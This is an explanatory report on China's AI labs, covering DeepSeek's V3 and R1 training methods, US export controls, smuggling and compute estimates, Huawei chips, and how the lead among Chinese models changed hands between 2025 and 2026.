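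The $5.6 million figure can fairly be compared only with the cost of another model's final training run. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars. By that comparison V3 was several times cheaper, which is impressive but far smaller than the gap between $5.6 million and the billions that American labs were raising. V3 also came out seven months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it was most often compared with, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability was falling quickly everywhere.

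### R1 and learning from checkable answers

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but did not publish the training method. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with its weights and a paper explaining how it worked.

DeepSeek began with an experimental version called R1-Zero. It gave the model maths, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check, and had it write 16 answers to each. The program gave points for a correct answer and for setting out the reasoning in the required format. The training software then compared each answer with the average for its group:

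advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns one point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

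DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without giving it examples of how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, its answers grew longer, it began checking its own work, and its score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on thousands of readable examples before giving it the same kind of training as R1-Zero, and later trained it on writing and general questions as well.

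*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 scored 79.2%. R1 scored lower than o1 on a test of factual knowledge (30% to 47%) and on one of two tests of practical programming.

Patel and colleagues noticed that the paper gave no figure for compute, and suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. A later version of the paper reported that the extra training took 147,000 chip hours on 512 chips, or $294,000 at the same rental price. That figure excludes the cost of V3 and, again, of earlier experiments.

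### January 2025

DeepSeek's free chatbot drew more traffic than Claude or Gemini within days. Investors worried that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion, or 17%, of its market value. Liang, who had given only two media interviews in two years, appeared on state television at a government symposium with officials and the heads of state-owned companies, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Many Chinese companies and government offices connected R1 to their internal systems. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes much of this as a fad, though some corporate customers stayed.

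R1 was close to the best models in the world but not clearly ahead of them. On 24 January it tied for first with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the version of Arena's ranking that corrects for writing style. OpenAI had already announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1. Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. Patel and colleagues thought it was about as good as R1, though it got none of the attention.

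R1 also had close rivals in China. Alibaba had released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024. Moonshot announced its own, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. It used a similar training method and had a similar AIME score. The big difference was that anyone could download R1's weights, while Moonshot kept its model's weights private.

### How the lead closed

The scores that Chinese companies published on AIME 2024 show how short DeepSeek's lead was. The test has only 30 problems, so a three-point gap amounts to one problem.

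| Date (2025) | Company | Model | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek | R1 | 79.8% |
| 20 January | Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% |
| March | Alibaba | QwQ-32B | 79.5% |
| April | ByteDance | Seed1.5-Thinking | 86.7% |
| April | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 85.7% |
| May | DeepSeek | R1-0528 | 91.4% |

DeepSeek retook the lead in May, but by then several companies were alternating in first place. It had been ahead on price since V2 but on ability only since V3, so it never stayed clearly ahead for several rounds of releases.

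DeepSeek had made it easier for rivals to catch up. It described the group-comparison method in 2024, almost a year before R1. With R1 it published the training steps, many of the settings and the weights. It also used R1 to produce most of a set of 800,000 worked examples, trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them, and released the resulting models. Anyone could now use R1 to produce similar examples and teach another model to reason, which is a form of distillation. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had also trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

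On 18 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release, ByteDance's Seed team and Tsinghua University published a reproduction of DeepSeek's R1-Zero method in a paper called *DAPO*. They used the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on which DeepSeek had tested the method and reached 47% on AIME. The ByteDance team first tried the algorithm as DeepSeek had published it, got only 30%, and complained that important details were missing. They then made four changes, including skipping problems where the model's answers were all right or all wrong. The changes raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used, and the team published its code and data.

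So a strong team could learn from the R1 paper what to aim for and most of what to try, though the paper was not a complete recipe. Alibaba used the same group-comparison algorithm to train Qwen3, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, released that July, used DeepSeek's compressed attention. Other developers reused the weights directly. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes new models made by combining the weights of DeepSeek models.

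It is hard to say how much DeepSeek's openness helped rivals catch up. Moonshot and Alibaba were working on reasoning before R1 came out and would probably have succeeded anyway. R1's publication seems to have saved them some months, and it probably helped labs that had started later even more.

### Why the labs gave their weights away

Liang knew that others would copy DeepSeek's work. He argued in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that could keep coming up with new ideas. DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing its work, and doing so earned it respect and pleased its researchers, who liked to see others build on what they had done. Liang also wanted China to contribute to the technology rather than just use it, and thought a strong community of developers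 mattered more than quick profits.

These reasons suited a company that did not need to earn much. DeepSeek gets nothing from companies that run its open weights on their own machines, but many customers would rather pay DeepSeek to run a model for them. In February 2025 it calculated that a day's use of its models was worth up to $562,027 at its listed prices, more than six times the cost of the chips for that day.

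Other labs had more commercial motives. Alibaba expected open models, like its earlier price cuts, to bring customers to its cloud. Baidu's Robin Li had long defended closed models, but in February 2025 he said the company had learned from DeepSeek how much open weights help a model spread. Baidu published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models that June. A lab that is behind also has less to lose by publishing its best model than one that is ahead, though companies seldom give this as a reason.

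### The start-ups that stopped

KrASIA carried a report in 2024, before R1's release, that two of the six start-ups had already cut their pre-training teams and moved towards applications. It did not name the two companies.

01.AI told its pre-training and infrastructure teams in mid-December 2024 that they would be reassigned, and by the end of the month Alibaba had made offers to members of the pre-training team. The two companies announced a joint laboratory on 2 January 2025. Sources told Yicai Global that Alibaba had agreed a price for about 60 people (*Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*), but Lee denied that there had been a sale.

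Lee explained the decision on 7 January by saying that only technology giants could afford to train very large models, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. 01.AI owned no chips and had earned about 100 million yuan ($14 million) in 2024. It would keep training models, but none larger than its existing Yi-Lightning. This decision came before R1's release, so R1 did not cause it, though R1 pushed the company further in the same direction. In late January Chinese chief executives began asking for DeepSeek's models, and 01.AI made them its "primary bet", Lee told The Decoder.

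After R1, Baichuan stopped competing to build the best general-purpose model. Its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, announced in an open letter on the company's second anniversary, in April 2025, that it would focus on medicine, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025). Early that year, the company had shown it could train a large model by building a medical one from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek used for V3.

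In March 2025 Lee predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive in China, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). Liang had guessed in 2024 that two or three of the six start-ups might last. Four of them, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, were still training their own large models in 2026. Although DeepSeek's free models had made it pointless for a start-up to train a worse one, they had also made it cheaper for these four to improve on them.

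## Chips and export controls, 2022 to 2026

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and issued its first general rule against selling advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. In 2025 the Chinese government also began limiting purchases of Nvidia chips, so a Chinese lab that wants them may now need permission from both governments.

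### Chips designed around the rules

The 2022 rule limited a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800 and the A800, a version of the A100. Both had slower connections but kept their full arithmetic speed. In October 2023 the US tightened the limits on arithmetic, which ended sales of both chips to China. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200 sold elsewhere, but it could read its memory very quickly. Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while answering users depends more on memory speed, so the H20 was better for running models than for training them.

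ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many of these chips Chinese customers bought legally.

| Chip | Legal sales to China | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
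| AMD MI308X | Mostly the same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The total is about 460,000 H100-equivalents. A quarter of it came from the H800, which was legal for only a year.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. One aim was to stop chips reaching China through third countries, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. But it had been stricter than the Biden administration on sales to China itself, and had required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip since April. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

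### Beijing's own limits

The US lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20. By early 2026 the US had also agreed to allow H200 sales to China, but China limited imports to give its own chipmakers priority, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Hong Kong had also received very few, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

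The next month Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200 deliveries, deciding each request separately. The US had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 of the chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

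The House Foreign Affairs Committee made US AI chip licence records public in November (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some of the buyers were on a Pentagon list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military. If all the chips were H200s, they would add the computing power of about 900,000 H100s, since the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed. But a licence only permits a sale, and Beijing still decides how many chips enter the country. The US still bans sales of Nvidia's newest and fastest chips to China.

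### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies could generally rent chips in other countries even when they could not import them. In June 2026, the US pointed out in guidance that their overseas subsidiaries were not free to buy the chips. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers saw it mainly as a clarification, according to *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

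ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), mostly in Southeast Asia. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. The estimate combines tender documents and press reports about individual data centres with an allowance for undiscovered deals.

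ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs could use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A commenter on the article questioned this, and the objection seems right because the chips mostly exchange data with each other during training, not with the lab. Rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

On 19 November 2026 the US restricted this kind of renting. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already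 serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule closes a way round existing restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive a week earlier, following scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. If the US refuses most of the licences, Chinese companies could lose roughly a third of the compute that ChinaTalk counts.

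### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five largest US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the leading US hyperscalers, and China's share had fallen since early 2024.

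To get these figures, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each manufacturer had sold, using financial reports, analysts' figures and press coverage, and then divided the chips among buyers. It converted them to H100-equivalents by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, it ran the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reported the median, according to its description of the method. Top speed doesn't account for memory or software, so the conversion understates how useful the H20 is for answering users and probably overstates how useful Chinese chips are, because their software is weaker.

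The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. It also covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, although several other Chinese companies also make AI chips. The breakdown below uses ChinaTalk's estimates.

| Source of compute, through 2025 | H100-equivalents | Included in the 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | Yes |
| Other Chinese chips | 203,000 | No |
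| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | No |
| Total | 2,842,000 | |

The first two rows total about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or 5.8% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. This fits Epoch AI's figure, but ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI, so it isn't independent confirmation. Using Epoch AI's own, higher estimate for smuggled chips raises China's share to about 9%, and including all five sources raises it to about 14%.

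ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. A companion article also estimates about 2.8 million, based on the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a later estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is a little more than xAI had at the time.

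Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases made up most of that total. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers (about 141,000 H100-equivalents), and Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000. Epoch AI then adjusted for doubtful allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold and added an allowance for chips that did not pass through dealers, which gave 700,000.

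The adjustment for undetected smuggling is close to a guess. Epoch AI assumes, as its median, that investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000.

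Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Restricted chips are also traded on a small scale. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in seven months.

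### Huawei's output

Epoch AI's median estimates are that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. But Huawei's newest chip does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

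The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Half of the Huawei chips planned for 2026 use slower memory that China can make in large quantities. Another 430,000 or so depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

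US controls also keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips into one system. Even so, its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

The other Chinese chipmakers are much smaller. Alibaba's chip company T-Head had sold about 470,000 chips, but together they had only as much computing power as 70,500 H100s. Chips from different makers also need different software and connections, so a lab can't easily combine them for one large training run. It can still use them for experiments and for answering users.

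### Dividing the total among the companies

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for research, training and answering users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) derived this estimate from OpenAI's disclosed data-centre capacity of 1.9 gigawatts and the power needs of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 1.74 million, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab at 1 million and SpaceXAI at 615,000.

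By these figures, OpenAI had more compute than all Chinese companies combined legally owned, and about as much as there was in mainland China, including smuggled chips. To match OpenAI, one Chinese company would have needed 61% of ChinaTalk's total of 2.84 million, or 36% if the true total were 4.8 million, the top of ChinaTalk's range.

Epoch AI has left the breakdown by Chinese company for later work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ByteDance had 30% of the total, Alibaba 20%, Tencent 15% and everyone else the remaining 35%.

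| Holder | Assumed share | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 30% | 853,000 | 49% |
| Alibaba | 20% | 568,000 | 33% |
| Tencent | 15% | 426,000 | 24% |
| All others together | 35% | 995,000 | 57% |

The comparison overstates how much compute the Chinese labs have, because these companies also use chips to recommend videos, place advertisements and serve cloud customers. Epoch AI guesses that the labs at Google and Meta each use roughly half of their parent's compute. If ByteDance's lab did too, it would have about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI, and less than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American labs.

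According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek may also still have the 50,000 or so Nvidia chips that Patel and colleagues attributed to it and High-Flyer in early 2025. Even if each of those were as fast as an H100, DeepSeek would have about 3% as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. ByteDance has a licence for up to 100,000 H200s, which indicates the scale of its compute but not the total. Less information is available about Alibaba and Moonshot, and it is easy to count the same chips twice because Moonshot uses Alibaba's cloud.

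### Did the controls hold Chinese labs back?

Liang's 2024 complaint that DeepSeek's problem was chips, not money, is good evidence that the controls hurt. So is Cunningham's report that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes much of the preference for Nvidia chips to buggy, poorly documented software for the Chinese ones, and predicts that developers will use Chinese chips mainly when they can't get Western ones.

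*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping the controls. It calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, and expects Chinese labs to use them to close the gap with American models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that chips matter even if Chinese models catch up, because the country with more chips can use AI more widely.

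Others argue that scarcity made Chinese labs more inventive. Brookings cites methods like those in DeepSeek's V2 and V3, as well as storing weights with fewer bits. It reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 came close to GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute, but concedes that distillation from American models may explain part of this. A Huawei executive went further in 2025 and claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions, but Huawei itself sells such chips.

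*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them efficiently after the 2022 controls. Chinese developers also made more copies of open language-model code around major US policy announcements. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, or about one extra copy per project every seven weeks, against 0.012 for American developers. Copying measures interest in open models more than efficiency. The timing also makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate, because ChatGPT appeared soon after the first controls and would have increased Chinese interest in language models anyway.

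The controls could have made Chinese labs more efficient and still left them worse off. An efficient lab can still do more with more chips, and American labs can copy the methods that Chinese labs publish. The evidence that the controls hurt Chinese labs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they backfired, though nobody can observe how the labs would have done without the controls. Since mid-2025, Beijing's own import limits have also caused some of the harm.

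### LongCat 2.0, trained on Chinese chips

The controls would matter much less if Chinese labs could train frontier models on Chinese chips at a similar cost. The best test so far is LongCat 2.0, which Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them per token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, which works out at about 10²⁵ operations, twice as many as for Qwen3-235B.

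Meituan did not name the chip but disclosed that it had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimated that the run would have taken about 33 days, allowing for breakdowns and assuming that the chips did useful work at 30% of their top speed, a rate Huawei had reported for another model. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version. Its account is plausible, but the company did not disclose how long the run took or how often chips failed.

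The cluster had the computing power of about 17,000 H100s, around 1% of what OpenAI had. LongCat scores about the same as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and far below the best models.

DeepSeek's V4 is weaker evidence because DeepSeek has not shown that it used Huawei's chips for pre-training, the most demanding part of training. It did adapt the model to those chips and reportedly used them for some of the training.

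A stronger model would be harder to train this way. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably took a little over twice as many operations to train as LongCat. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could pre-train K3 in about 49 days, though breakdowns could stretch that to 146. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could in theory do it in about five days. The final run may also use only a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, so a lab would need the cluster for many months of experiments first.

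## How the Chinese lead changed hands, July 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025 DeepSeek had the best Chinese model, R1-0528, with Alibaba's Qwen3 close behind, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025). By May 2026 the lead had changed hands eight times among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot then released two models, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, that came close to the best in the world. In December 2026 Moonshot and MiniMax shared first place in China.

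### From Kimi K2 to DeepSeek V3.2

In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model trained mainly to write code and use tools. It has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Within weeks, Zhipu released GLM-4.5, a smaller model that could either answer at once or reason first.

Alibaba took the lead that month by improving a model it already had, Qwen3-235B. The version released on 25 July specialised in long reasoning and reached 145.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's December 2025 scores, compared with 139.4 for the April version and 141.8 for DeepSeek's R1-0528. In September Alibaba previewed Qwen3-Max, one of the first Chinese models with more than a trillion parameters, according to *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026). Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that Qwen3-Max took about three times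 as much compute to train as Qwen3-235B. But it scored slightly lower, probably because it did not reason before answering.

On 6 November Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons between steps and can use tools 200 to 300 times in a row. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, rated it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Both models solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. K2 Thinking got little attention, with a tenth as many first-month downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as DeepSeek's R1.

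DeepSeek's V3.2 moved narrowly ahead on 1 December. For each new token, V3.2 selects the earlier tokens most likely to matter and ignores the rest, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-235B, K2 Thinking, V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 each took between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so their similar ability is not surprising.

### The rush before DeepSeek V4

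In January 2026 Moonshot retook the lead with Kimi K2.5, which can read images and split a job among many copies of itself. Nearly every other leading Chinese lab released a flagship model before the Chinese New Year on 17 February. According to recodechinaai's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, they hurried because of rumours that DeepSeek was about to launch V4. ByteDance's Seed 2.0, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 all came out in February. Neither GLM-5 nor Qwen3.5 matched K2.5 on the ECI.

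DeepSeek did not release V4 until 24 April. It was the company's first model with more than a trillion parameters, and the Pro version took more than twice as much compute to train as V3.2. Other labs had been racing to release their models before V4, and by then Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba all had models that scored higher on Epoch AI's measure, so V4 did not put DeepSeek back in first place.

In June, the Chinese leader depended on the ranking. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, fourth in the world and first among open-weights models (The Next Web, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax's M3 both scored 44. But on the ECI, GLM-5.2 was half a point behind Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max. GLM-5.2 also improved on GLM-5.1's speed. In both, a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the main model accepts or rejects them. GLM-5.2 accepts an average of 5.47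 tokens at a time, up from 4.56 for GLM-5.1, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

### Who led, and for how long

The table compares models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu on the ECI. It leaves out ByteDance and Tencent and ends on 16 June 2026, when Zhipu released GLM-5.2.

| Led from | Company | Model | ECI score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 145.0 | 104 |
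| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 25 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek | V3.2 | 146.6 | 57 |
| 27 January 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 148.4 | 63 |
| 31 March 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.6 Plus | 149.4 | 7 |
| 7 April 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | 13 |
| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 29 |
| 19 May 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 28 or more |

Alibaba led for 139 of these 326 days, Moonshot for 117, DeepSeek for 57 and Zhipu for 13. The margins were tiny, and each new leader's range overlaps with its predecessor's, so some of these changes may not be real. For example, Epoch AI's range for V3.2 is 143.6 to 152.7, and the one for K2 Thinking is almost the same.

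In the United States the lead changed much less often.

| Led from | Company | Models | ECI score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, then GPT-5 Pro | 150.0 to 150.5 | 103 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 154.7 to 161.3 | 187 or more |

Individual American models rarely led for long, but OpenAI kept replacing its own best model. It led for all but 23 days of this period and came closer to being a standout lab than any Chinese company did. But much of that lead depends on OpenAI's expensive Pro versions. Without them, the lead would have changed five times, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would have led from 9 June. That is still fewer than the seven changes in China after Alibaba took the lead in July 2025.

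The Chinese companies were also closer together at two of the three dates below, which compare each company's best model so far.

| Date | Top three US companies | Gap, first to third | Top three Chinese companies | Gap, first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | OpenAI 154.7, Google 153.4, Anthropic 149.6 | 5.1 | DeepSeek 146.6, Moonshot 146.1, Alibaba 145.0 | 1.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI 157.9, Anthropic 155.6, Google 155.1 | 2.8 | Alibaba 149.4, Moonshot 148.4, DeepSeek 146.6 | 2.8 |
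| 16 June 2026 | OpenAI 161.3, Anthropic 161.0, Google 155.1 | 6.2 | Alibaba 153.2, Zhipu 152.7, Moonshot 151.4 | 1.8 |

The best score in the world has been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the June gap between Alibaba and Moonshot equaled less than two months of progress, and the June gap between OpenAI and Google equaled about five months.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2, and can take in about a million tokens at once. In Arena's blind tests, developers preferred the web pages K3 made to those of every leading American model, Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking.

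K3 was very good but not the best model in the world. Moonshot published its results on 35 tests. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies choose which results to publish, so the true comparison may be less favourable to K3. On Artificial Analysis' index, K3 was three points behind Anthropic's best model and two behind OpenAI's.

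K3's lead within China was unusually large. Zhipu, in second place, was six points behind, twice the gap between K3 and the best model in the world. K3 was also expensive for a Chinese model. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable. American companies were already using cheaper Chinese models for routine work. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had halved its AI spending partly by moving staff to Kimi and GLM.

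K3's lead seems to have lasted no more than three months. In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max passed it on Artificial Analysis' agentic index. By October, two Chinese models with published weights, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored at least as high as K3 on a new version of the main index.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more post-training, on 23 October 2026. According to Moonshot's launch post, the company trained it on hundreds of kinds of work using reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

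The extra training mostly improved K3's ability to carry out long tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares Artificial Analysis' results for the two models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes jobs by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 13% to 67%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it rose only from 47% to 52%, and on a physics test from 23% to 25%.

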